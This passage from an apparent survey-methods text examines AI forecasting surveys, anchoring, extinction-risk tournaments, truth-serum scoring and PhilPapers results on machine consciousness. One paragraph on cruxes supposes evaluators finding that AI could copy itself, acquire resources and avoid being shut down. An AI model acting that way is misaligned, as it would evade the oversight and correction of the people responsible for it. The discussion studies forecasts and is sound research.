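- They expected AI to write good high-school history essays by 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 got the top grade on the Advanced Placement exam in US history, which includes essays, in 2023.
- The 2023 respondents gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition within ten years. It took about two. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90.

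Researchers in the 2023 survey also forecast when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, without further human input. Their combined date was later than 2047, the date for HLMI. The two dates are inconsistent, because solving such a problem is a task and HLMI means that machines are better than people at every task. Researchers also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could solve a famous open problem or prove theorems good enough for top journals.

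Whole occupations have changed less than single tasks. Machines can't yet do the whole job of a truck driver or a surgeon, but the 2016 forecasts for these were 2027 and 2053, which are still in the future.

More recent panels have also underestimated progress on tests of AI ability. The Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts and skilled forecasters since 2025. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that scores on such tests rose faster than most of the panel had predicted for the near term. Underestimating progress in mathematics and programming doesn't prove that the dates for HLMI are also too late, since HLMI also requires physical work.

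Milestone dates are hard to compare between surveys. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compared with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, despite six or seven years of progress. This may be partly an artefact, because the team kept tasks on the list whether or not AI could already do them, and the questions count forward from the day of the survey. A task that AI had mastered in 2021 could not get a date before 2023.

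The milestones could still serve as seed questions. Grace and colleagues noted in 2017 that these forecasts would eventually show how reliable individual experts are. Now that many of the dates have passed, someone with access to the respondents' answers could give more weight to those who did well, as Cooke's method does. The weights would then reflect skill at forecasting AI, the subject the experts were asked about.

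### Anchoring

The years and percentages printed in a question may also influence the answers. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the classic experiment on this effect, known as anchoring. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of each participant, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65, even though the number had no bearing on the question. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

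Anchoring also affects professionals. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents in Arizona inspect a house and estimate its value. The agents all received the same information except for the asking price, which the researchers varied. The average valuation was about $67,800 when the asking price was $65,900, and about $75,200 when it was $83,900. The difference between the valuations was 41% of the difference between the asking prices. For business students it was 48%, so experience reduced the effect only a little.

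Anchors can influence experts even when they carry no relevant information, as a house's asking price might. In *Playing Dice with Criminal Sentences*, Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack (2006) gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and a pair of loaded dice. The participants considered whether the sentence, in months, should be higher or lower than the number they rolled. Those who rolled a 3 then chose an average sentence of 5.3 months, and those who rolled a 9 chose 7.8 months.

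The anchoring effect has held up well. In 2014 the psychologist Richard Klein and colleagues repeated 13 well-known experiments with more than 6,000 participants in 36 groups. Their four anchoring questions, on matters such as the height of Mount Everest, all produced larger effects than the original study. The effect seems to depend on people considering the number. In a 2018 follow-up, participants estimated the sales of a phone called either the P17 or the P97, and the name made almost no difference to their estimates.

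Thinking of reasons why an anchor might be wrong reduces its effect. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low figure. The two groups' valuations differed by about 1,000 marks. When the experimenter first asked why the suggested figure might be wrong, the difference fell to about 350 marks.

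A survey organiser can ask respondents to argue against an example, but can't easily do so for every number in the response format. It is more practical to leave out unnecessary numbers, vary the rest at random and publish how much the answers change. Grace's two formats do part of this, but they don't isolate the effect of anchoring, because the groups differ in what they estimate as well as in whether they see years or percentages.

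Descriptions, like numbers, can suggest a normal range. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which of three scenarios would best match reality in 2030: slow, moderate or rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. Bouchard objected that the scenarios could anchor people on fast progress, since none described stagnation. Murphy answered that people who expected even less progress could still choose "slow" as the best match. Both could be right, and a second version with a slower bottom scenario would have shown how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers.

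### Percentages and odds

The largest effect of this kind comes from a question about human extinction. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates and asked for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would go extinct by 2100. The median answer was 5%. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Their median answer was 1 in 15 million, lower by a factor of 750,000.

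The follow-up changed the examples and the response format together, so it can't show which change mattered more. It also doesn't show which answer is better, because the percentage format may have inflated the risk estimates and the lightning example may have anchored people on tiny numbers.

Estimates of small probabilities are especially vulnerable to wording and anchoring because a percentage scale offers few ways to express them. Someone answering in whole numbers has 98 options between 1% and 100% but none between 0% and 1%, where one in a thousand and one in a billion both fall. An error of five percentage points matters little in the middle of the scale, since going from 50% to 55% raises the odds by a factor of only 1.2, but near the bottom it makes a negligible risk look serious. On a "1 in X" scale, respondents may instead give estimates that are far too low, because it is easy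 to add a few more zeros.

Errors near zero also tend to be upward, because nobody can enter less than 0%. Suppose 100 people all believe a risk is 1 in 10,000, but five of them misunderstand the question and write 50%. The mean rises to about 2.5%, which is 250 times what everyone believes. The median doesn't change in this case, but it is also distorted if the format shifts most of the answers, as it did in the institute's test.

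Most people also have no experience of such small chances. They can compare a 30% chance of rain with days they remember, but nothing they remember helps them tell one in a million from one in a billion. An example in the question may be their only point of comparison.

The finding bears on the best-known number from Grace's surveys, the median probability of 5% that HLMI will have an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. Grace and colleagues also asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment more directly, in three other questions, and the medians were all 5% or 10%. That is good evidence that the exact wording matters little here. But respondents answered all of these questions in percentages, so the results can't show what AI researchers would say if asked for odds.

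In the FAQ, Grace doubts that the researchers' 5% stands for something tiny. People who believed the risk was one in a million and felt they had to enter a whole number would put 0% or 1%. Many respondents also gave 10% or more, and it would be strange if they were all trying to express a minute risk. These are good reasons to doubt that AI researchers' answers would fall as far as the graduates' did. They are weaker reasons to doubt that some people use 5% to mean "unlikely, but worth worrying about", without having a particular number in mind.

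Grace adds that researchers who have thought a lot about the effects of advanced AI give similar or somewhat higher probabilities than those who haven't. If 5% were a careless answer, more thought should have lowered it. But as Grace and colleagues acknowledge, the people who were already worried may be the ones who chose to think about the subject. The next survey could easily test the 5% answer directly by giving half of the AI researchers a percentage box and the other half a "1 in X" box, and showing the lightning example to half of each group.

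## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: discussion and incentives without a known answer

The AI researchers in Grace's surveys answered alone, in about 15 minutes, with no reward for accuracy. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and skilled forecasters spent four months making predictions about human extinction, arguing about them in teams and competing for money. The organisers hoped the two groups would converge, and they also needed a way to reward good answers about the year 2100. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had pointed out in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good early indicators are hard to find.

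### How the tournament worked

About half of the 169 participants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or climate change. The rest were superforecasters, people who had been unusually accurate in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's earlier tournaments. Forecasts in those tournaments covered matters such as foreign elections and the price of gold, usually no more than two years ahead.

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped to run the 2022 tournament, described its four stages in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*:

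1. Participants made their forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, experts joined teams of experts, and everyone could revise.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that experts and superforecasters had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants also wrote down their reasons, which came to more than five million words. The private first stage keeps people from anchoring on a teammate's number and gives the organisers a baseline for measuring persuasion.

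The organisers spent about six months on definitions. They defined "extinction" as a human population below 5,000 and "catastrophe" as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, both clear enough to leave little doubt about whether the event had happened.

For questions that would soon have answers, the organisers set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030. They calculated the bonuses with a proper scoring rule, under which people get the best expected score by stating what they believe. Under the simplest such rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.25 for saying 90%.

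No bonus of this kind works for forecasts of extinction by 2100. Few people care about a payment that far away, and nobody could collect it after an extinction. Survival would also reveal very little about which forecaster was more accurate, as Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out. If humanity is still here in 2100, a forecaster who gave extinction a 0.4% chance will have assigned 99.6% to what happened, and one who said 3% will have assigned 97%, a ratio of only 1.03. The organisers therefore paid participants for predicting other people's answers to the distant questions, and gave prizes for the comments that teammates voted most useful.

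Neither group was a representative sample. About 500 people applied, and research assistants used publications and work history to judge who counted as an expert. Some 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major threat to humanity. Karger thinks selection could also have worked in the other direction, because the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to take part, and three superforecasters declined because they thought the experts were wrong about the dangers.

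### What months of argument changed

| Event by 2100 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |

The experts' figures on the AI questions come only from AI specialists. The groups' forecasts were close on topics with long records, such as natural pandemics and global warming, and furthest apart on AI.

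This disagreement was there from the start. AI experts began with a median of 6% for extinction caused by AI and ended at 3%, while superforecasters went from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve times. Karger doubts that persuasion caused even this narrowing. News about AI safety could have moved the experts, and 51% of them dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

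The lack of movement is odd if each side respected the other's judgment. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two ideal reasoners who start from the same prior beliefs can't keep disagreeing once their current estimates are common knowledge, because each would treat the other's estimate as evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants instead looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, which is easier when no result is due that could embarrass them. As evidence, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how worried others were. The pattern fits their explanation, but it would also appear if those people sincerely expected AI to become dangerous only after it became much more capable.

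The format may have been partly to blame. Participants exchanged written comments online, often with long delays, and knew many of their teammates only as usernames. Karger recalls experts citing an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord and superforecasters replying that this was one man's opinion. The superforecaster Peter McCluskey, quoted in Astral Codex Ten, thought 59 questions were far too many for a serious debate about any of them. McCluskey, who was more worried about AI than most superforecasters, also noticed nobody in the discussions with substantial expertise in machine learning. If his experience was typical, the tournament's "AI experts" may have known more about arguments for AI risk than about building AI systems.

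Bad timing is a less convincing excuse. The forecasts closed a month before ChatGPT's release, but when the institute asked some participants again in May 2023, most had not changed their minds.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. AI could raise the other risks, which would explain some of the correlation. But participants may also have started with different views of how fragile civilisation is, and a debate about AI alone would not resolve that difference.

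### Looking for cruxes

The institute tested some of these explanations in April and May 2023 by bringing together 22 people who disagreed far more strongly about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and other people in effective altruism recommended the 11 concerned participants.

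This time the participants discussed one subject for eight weeks, on video calls as well as in writing. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that their changes had nothing to do with the arguments they had heard. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor engagement is unlikely to explain the disagreement.

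Much of the work went into finding cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's mind about a larger question. Participants proposed events that might happen by 2030, then estimated how likely each was and what they would believe about AI risk if it did or didn't happen. An event is a useful crux if it would change a person's estimate a lot and has a reasonable chance of happening. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, a forecaster puts the risk from AI at 3% and the chance of a deadly cyberattack at 15%. The forecaster would still put the risk from AI at 3% after such an attack, so the question has no value as a crux.

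One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. A positive finding would have raised the sceptics' estimate from 0.1% to 1%. But they gave such a finding only about a 1% chance, so it added about 0.009 percentage points to the change they could expect. A negative finding would have reassured the concerned group, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities.

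The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* reports that one of the top cruxes would be expected to close about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points. Strong cruxes are hard to find because people who expected a single observation to bring them together would already disagree less. Several observations could narrow the gap more than one, but their effects can't simply be added because the project didn't measure how the cruxes depended on each other.

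Despite the gap between their headline numbers, the two groups gave similar answers to some longer-term questions. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low human well-being. They differed greatly on timing. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

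The two groups also started from different comparisons. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants reasoned that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Events by 2030 could not prove either comparison wrong, so the disagreement resembles the one between a global workspace theorist and a biological naturalist over machine consciousness.

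For both groups, one highly informative crux was whether their own peers would change their minds. Being influenced by peers may be sensible, since they notice evidence that one person misses, but it also means that 11 people who trust each other provide fewer than 11 independent opinions.

### The first forecasts to come due

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's short-term questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong...* reports the results on AI. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

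| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more in all four cases. This gives some reason to trust the experts more on this subject. But the four results are closer to one test than to four independent ones, because the same rapid improvement in language models lay behind them all.

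The experts expected too much progress in climate technology. Their median forecast for the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024 was $3.50 per kilogram, and the superforecasters' was $4.50. The actual cost was $7.50. The experts forecast that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters forecast 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. A general tendency to expect fast technological change would explain both the experts' better results on AI and their worse results on climate technology.

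The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both did much better than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's forecast.

The correlations between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of the risks in 2100 were all close to zero. Giving accurate forecasters more weight, as Cooke's method does using seed questions, would therefore not favour either side. More questions can be scored in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

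### A panel that answers again

The tournament recorded opinion in one summer, but the Forecasting Research Institute surveys its panel of AI experts every month, as it explains in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Members include computer scientists, people from AI companies, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. The institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public for comparison. Topics change from one wave to the next. For instance, the institute devoted the fourth wave to whether AI that helps to develop better AI would greatly speed up progress.

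The eighth wave, which the Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026, was the first to repeat a question from the summer of 2025. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the wave covered the long-term effects of AI on society, the arrival of artificial general intelligence, and METR's "time horizon", which is the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take a skilled person.

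Asking the same people again avoids a problem with Grace's surveys, where a change between waves could come from new respondents. An organiser can see who changed their answers after a surprising result and compare early forecasts with what happened. But members who leave a panel may differ from those who stay, and people who answer every month may remember and defend their earlier estimates.

Readers can also easily mistake the panel's answers about slow, moderate and rapid progress for predictions about the world, when they are predictions about opinion. Members estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030. The experts' average for rapid progress was 23%, which is not the same as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A member who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected 23% of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 23%. So would a member who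 gave rapid progress a 23% chance and expected the whole panel to agree on which scenario had occurred.

### Reciprocal scoring

In peer prediction, organisers ask people what others will say, because those answers become known even if the truth never does. The tournament used a version called reciprocal scoring for its long-term questions. Participants gave their own probability, then predicted the answers of the superforecasters and of the experts. They could earn more the closer their predictions were to those groups' actual answers.

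The idea is that good evidence should influence other people too. Someone who finds a strong reason to think a risk is 3%, and expects a well-informed group to find it too, should predict that the group will say about 3%. This works only if forecasters think the group is competent and honest, and has not missed anything important that they know. Forecasters who are sure the group is wrong earn the most by predicting its mistake. Karger notes that the choice of group is crucial, since someone predicting how random New Yorkers would answer a complex question might just say 50%.

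Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions whose answers would soon be known. A third received no reward for accuracy, a third earned more the closer their forecasts were to the truth, and a third earned more the closer their forecasts were to those of a group of superforecasters. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group. But predicting superforecasters' answers is a good way to predict the outcome of short-term questions because superforecasters have a good record on them, and they have no such record on extinction.

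In the tournament, the people who best predicted others' answers also gave lower estimates of every extinction risk. This may not be a good reason to believe the lower estimates. Superforecasters did better than experts at this task only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasting with each other for years, so the scores may partly measure how well they know each other.

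### The Bayesian truth serum and the "surprisingly popular" rule

The economist Drazen Prelec proposed a way to reward honest answers in 2004, under the name "Bayesian truth serum". Respondents choose an answer and also predict what share of people will choose each one. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted:

ln(actual share ÷ predicted share)

Suppose that 60% of respondents answer yes to a question and 40% answer no, and that everyone predicted 75% yes and 25% no. Answering yes then scores ln(0.60 ÷ 0.75), or −0.22, and answering no scores ln(0.40 ÷ 0.25), or 0.47. (With varied predictions, the method uses their geometric mean.) Respondents also lose points for inaccurate predictions, in this case 0.05 each.

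Answering honestly is the best strategy because people's own opinions are evidence of how common those opinions are. Someone who loves a film has a reason to think many others love it too, a reason that people who disliked it lack. Those who love it should therefore expect it to be more popular than people predict on average, so "I loved it" is their best answer. The proof assumes that the group is large, that its members start from the same beliefs about how opinions are distributed and treat their own opinion as evidence in the same way, and that the others answer honestly.

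Prelec and Ray Weaver tested the scoring in 2013 by asking people which items they recognised on lists that mixed real items with invented ones. People claimed to recognise fewer invented items when their pay depended on their truth serum score. In a 2012 survey of more than 2,000 psychologists by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec, 1.7% of the truth serum group admitted to having falsified data, compared with 0.6% of the others. Both studies suggest that the method encourages honest answers, though it does not ensure that those answers are correct.

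In 2017 Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy used the same two questions to look for the correct answer. Their "surprisingly popular" rule selects the answer that is more popular than people predicted. In the example, 60% answered yes and 40% answered no, but people had predicted 75% and 25%, so the rule selects no, against the majority.

To see why this can work, suppose everyone knows that 85% of people will answer yes if the claim is true, and that 60% will if it is false, because it sounds plausible. Respondents who answer yes think the claim is 72% likely to be true, so they predict that 78% will answer yes, a figure between 60% and 85%. Those who answer no think it is 41% likely to be true and predict 70%. If the claim is false, 60% will answer yes, and the average prediction will be about 75%. If it is true, 85% will answer yes, which is more than anyone predicted. Comparing the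 vote with the predictions therefore shows whether the claim is true, even though no respondent knows.

A typical question in the 2017 study was whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people wrongly say yes and expect others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect many others to say yes, so fewer people say yes than predicted. Prelec and colleagues tried the rule on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions that dermatologists judged from pictures, and the prices of artworks. The rule made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

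All of those questions had answers that someone could look up, and some respondents to each had evidence connected to the truth. The calculation above fails without such evidence. Suppose that a language model learned from human writing to describe feelings, and would describe them the same way whether or not it was conscious. If experts had nothing better to go on, the same 60% would call it conscious in either case. If they had predicted that 75% would do so, the rule would still select "not conscious", but the gap between prediction and result would be evidence only that the experts had misjudged their colleagues' opinions.

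The rule can even select a shared error if the error is more common than people predict. If 90% of a field accepts a false theory and its members predict that 80% do, the rule selects that theory. It would also select a fringe belief that 10% of respondents hold if people predict 5%. The truth serum would reward the sincere believers in both cases, and reciprocal scoring would reward anyone who correctly predicted the field's mistaken answer.

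Peer predictions, such as those Caviola and Saad collected in their survey on digital minds, can still show how well researchers know the range of opinion in their own field.

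## The PhilPapers surveys: what philosophers answer and who responds

In 2009 David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed their fellow philosophers on 30 classic questions, such as whether God exists and whether people have free will. They also asked philosophers to predict how their colleagues would answer. Their larger survey in 2020 included a question about which beings are conscious, with AI systems among the options. Both are opinion polls. Nobody trained the respondents or asked them for probabilities, and no later event is expected to show who was right.

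### Whom the surveys reached

*What Do Philosophers Believe?* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2013) describes a survey of all 1,972 regular faculty members at 99 leading philosophy departments, 80 of which were in the United States or Britain. Of those invited, 931 (47%) completed it. For the 2020 survey, the organisers widened the target group to 7,685 philosophers, covering most philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. After up to three emails, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

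The 2020 survey had 100 questions. Everyone got the same 40, plus a random ten of the other 60. People could then carry on, and 925 answered all 100.

The questions are short. One of them, in full, is "Mind: physicalism or non-physicalism?" Respondents can "accept" an answer or "lean toward" it, and the published percentages usually add the two together. They can also accept both answers, choose an intermediate view, or say that they are undecided, that the question is too unclear, or that it has no true answer. The published tables put most of these replies under "other". Respondents can also skip a question or say that they are "insufficiently familiar with the issue".

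Most of these questions would fail the EPA's Clairvoyance Test, because two people who accept "physicalism" may have different claims in mind. Bourget and Chalmers kept the short labels because they thought longer descriptions would introduce new ambiguities and people would use the labels to report the results anyway.

### Three percentages from the same answers

Survey results on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice, depend heavily on who is counted. You can take a closed box alone, or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Two-boxers argue that the money is already there or it isn't, so taking both boxes always leaves you $1,000 better off. One-boxers point out that people who take only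 the closed box nearly always get $1 million.

In 2020, 714 of the 1,785 respondents skipped this question or said they didn't know the problem well enough. The table uses the counts in *Survey Results* from PhilPapers, the online philosophy index that hosts the survey.

| Who is counted | Respondents | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who completed the survey | 1,785 | 19% | 23% |
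| Without those who skipped or were unfamiliar | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| Only those who chose one side | 741 | 44% | 56% |

A journalist could report that fewer than a quarter of philosophers would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, or that most would, depending on whether respondents unfamiliar with the problem are counted. Excluding them makes sense if the aim is to learn what philosophers who know the problem think of it, while including them better shows how widespread a view is in the profession.

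Comparing results calculated by the two methods can also create a false trend. In the main 2009 results, which counted respondents unfamiliar with Newcomb's problem as "other", 31% favoured two-boxing. In the main 2020 results, which left such respondents out, 39% did. When the organisers counted both years the same way and looked only at comparable departments, the share was 31% in each.

### Which beings are conscious

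The question on consciousness reads "Other minds (for which groups are some members conscious?)". It was one of the 60 additional questions, so about 300 people had to answer it and the rest chose to. Respondents judged each of ten groups separately. The results below cover 1,092 people and exclude 72 who skipped the question or were unfamiliar with the issue.

| Group | Accept or lean toward | Reject or lean against | Neither |
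|---|---|---|---|
| Adult humans | 95.1% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Cats | 88.6% | 3.9% | 7.5% |
| Newborn babies | 84.3% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| Fish | 65.3% | 14.7% | 20.0% |
| Future AI systems | 39.2% | 26.8% | 34.0% |
| Flies | 34.5% | 38.4% | 27.1% |
| Worms | 24.2% | 46.6% | 29.2% |
| Plants | 7.2% | 79.7% | 13.1% |
| Current AI systems | 3.4% | 82.4% | 14.2% |
| Particles | 2.0% | 89.1% | 8.9% |

"Current" here means autumn 2020, two years before ChatGPT. "Future" has no end date, and since the question asks about "some members", a single conscious AI system in the next thousand years would make the claim true. The survey also did not define "AI system", so a respondent could accept the claim with a detailed simulation of a human brain in mind while believing that no language model will ever be conscious.

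About 67% of respondents to the PhilPapers survey said that the person in the "Chinese room" doesn't understand Chinese. In this thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle, someone who knows no Chinese answers questions in it by following rules for manipulating symbols, as a computer does. Only 33% accepted functionalism about consciousness, which is roughly the view that what makes a state conscious is the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. A philosopher who rejects functionalism can still expect conscious machines, for example because they think engineers will one day build machines with the right physical properties.

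The 39% is the share of respondents who accepted or leaned toward the view, however confident they were, so it is not a probability either. If every philosopher gave conscious AI a 60% chance, all of them might lean toward the view and the survey would report 100%, whereas if they all gave it 40%, the survey might report 0%. Many different sets of credences could produce the actual result. If those who accepted the claim were on average 55% confident in it and everyone else gave it 45%, the average credence would be 49%. If the first group were 60% confident and everyone else gave it 2%, the average would be 25%.

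The organisers also publish a weighted score, in which "accept" counts as 1, "lean toward" as 0.75, and "lean against" as 0.25. This keeps more of the information, but it is no closer to a probability, because the organisers did not ask respondents how confident they had to be to choose a "lean" answer.

*PhilPapers survey mini-series* (Pablo, 2019) invited users of the prediction site Metaculus to forecast the share of philosophers who would accept that some future AI systems are conscious. The combined forecast of the 59 participants was about 53%, almost 14 points too high. They may have overestimated philosophers' support for the idea, and may also have underestimated how many would avoid taking a side. Among the surveyed philosophers who did take a side, 59% accepted the claim.

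### Correcting for who responds

In 2020, 77% of the people invited didn't complete the survey, and their views could in principle change any result. About half of the respondents accepted or leaned toward physicalism. If all the missing philosophers rejected it, the share in the whole target group would be 12%, and if they all accepted it, 88%. The true figure is surely far from both limits, but narrowing the range requires assumptions about the people who didn't respond. Bourget and Chalmers wrote in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys* that the first survey's response rate of 47%, twice the 2020 rate, allowed reasonable inferences about the target group.

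The organisers distinguished two kinds of selection bias. One, "enthusiast bias", arises because some respondents carried on after their 50 required questions. It is easy to remove by counting only the people who had to answer a given question, since they are a random sample of all respondents. Removing it can change which answer comes first. Of everyone who saw the question "Immortality (would you choose it?)", 43% said yes and 40% said no. Among those who had to answer, 37% said yes and 44% said no, so people who chose to answer extra questions were apparently more likely to say yes.

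"Respondent bias" is harder to correct, because it concerns people who never answered anything. But the organisers had a database of nearly everyone they had invited. They inferred each person's specialism from publications and guessed gender from first names, then compared the respondents with the whole target group:

| Group | Share of respondents ÷ share of target group |
|---|---|
| Metaphysics and epistemology (including philosophy of mind) | 1.54 |
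| Science, logic and mathematics | 0.93 |
| Ethics, politics and other value theory | 0.89 |
| History of philosophy | 0.73 |
| Philosophical traditions (such as Asian or continental) | 0.51 |
| Men | 1.12 |
| Women | 0.77 |

They then gave less weight to respondents from overrepresented groups and more to those from underrepresented ones. If they had corrected for specialism alone, a metaphysician's answer would have had a weight of about two thirds, and an Asian philosophy specialist's answer a weight of about two.

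The correction barely changed most results. The share accepting physicalism fell from 50% to 49%. The largest change was in the share agreeing that true contradictions are impossible, which fell from 54% to 45%. The share accepting consciousness in future AI systems was 38% among respondents who had to answer, including those unfamiliar with the issue, and 35% after the correction.

That is reassuring about gender and specialism, but not about traits the database doesn't record. Reweighting treats the metaphysicians who answered as typical of those who didn't. If philosophers who think such surveys are silly also tend to hold particular views, weighting by specialism won't reveal the resulting bias. The organisers think other biases probably remain.

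### Specialists and everyone else

Decision theory is the field that studies Newcomb's problem. Of the 48 decision theorists who gave an answer in 2020, 73% would take both boxes, compared with 39% of all respondents.

Part of this gap exists because other philosophers are more often undecided. Among those who chose a side, about 77% of decision theorists and 54% of the others would take both boxes, so the gap shrinks from 34 points to 23. In 2009 it was 11 points by the same measure. With so few specialists, a handful of respondents can change the result substantially.

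One explanation for the gap is that decision theorists have spent years on the arguments and are less likely to misunderstand the set-up, for instance by thinking they could outwit the predictor. If the case for two boxes is sound but hard to appreciate, the people who have studied it most should be the most likely to accept it.

The other explanation is selection. Students who find the argument for two boxes compelling may be more likely to enjoy decision theory, impress teachers who agree with them, and get jobs in the field. The gap would then result from who becomes a decision theorist and would not be evidence about which choice is right.

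Philosophy of religion shows how large a gap selection might produce. About 78% of its specialists who took a side believed in God in 2020, against 17% of other philosophers. This is probably because religious people are drawn to the subject, and few atheists would attribute the gap to the specialists' greater knowledge. Some specialists may still have been persuaded by the arguments.

Philosophy students and faculty answer Newcomb's problem differently, and the surveys can't show whether this is because students learn better arguments as they go on or because one-boxers are more likely to leave philosophy. Among 217 philosophy undergraduates who took an open version of the 2009 survey, 18% chose one box, 16% chose two, and most gave some other answer. Faculty members preferred two boxes by 31% to 21%. Established philosophers seem fairly settled. Among those who answered both surveys, the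 shares choosing one box and two boxes each changed by less than two percentage points in 11 years, though some people could have switched in opposite directions. To find out more, an organiser would have to question students before they chose a specialism and follow them for years, including those who left philosophy.

Among respondents who took a side, philosophers of mind were more likely than other philosophers to accept that some fish are conscious (78% vs. 66%) and that some flies are (45% vs. 34%), but less likely to accept that the AI systems of 2020 were (0.9% vs. 4.3%). If the field attracted people who see consciousness everywhere, its members should also have been more likely to accept that machines are conscious. The pattern is therefore weak evidence that specialists' answers reflect their knowledge, though only 37 people in the whole survey accepted that the AI systems of the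 time were conscious.

There was no such gap for future AI systems. At the leading departments, 43% of philosophers of mind accepted that some would be conscious, the same share as among all philosophers there. Specialists in the philosophy of computing seem more open to the idea, at 58%, but only 19 of them answered. Two of the 19 (11%) thought that AI systems were already conscious.

### How well philosophers know their colleagues' views

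In 2009, 216 members of the target group also predicted how the group would answer. They greatly underestimated how many people would choose "other", so Bourget and Chalmers left those answers out of the comparison. On average, the remaining predictions were off by 15 percentage points.

| View | Average prediction | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic value is subjective | 68% | 46% |
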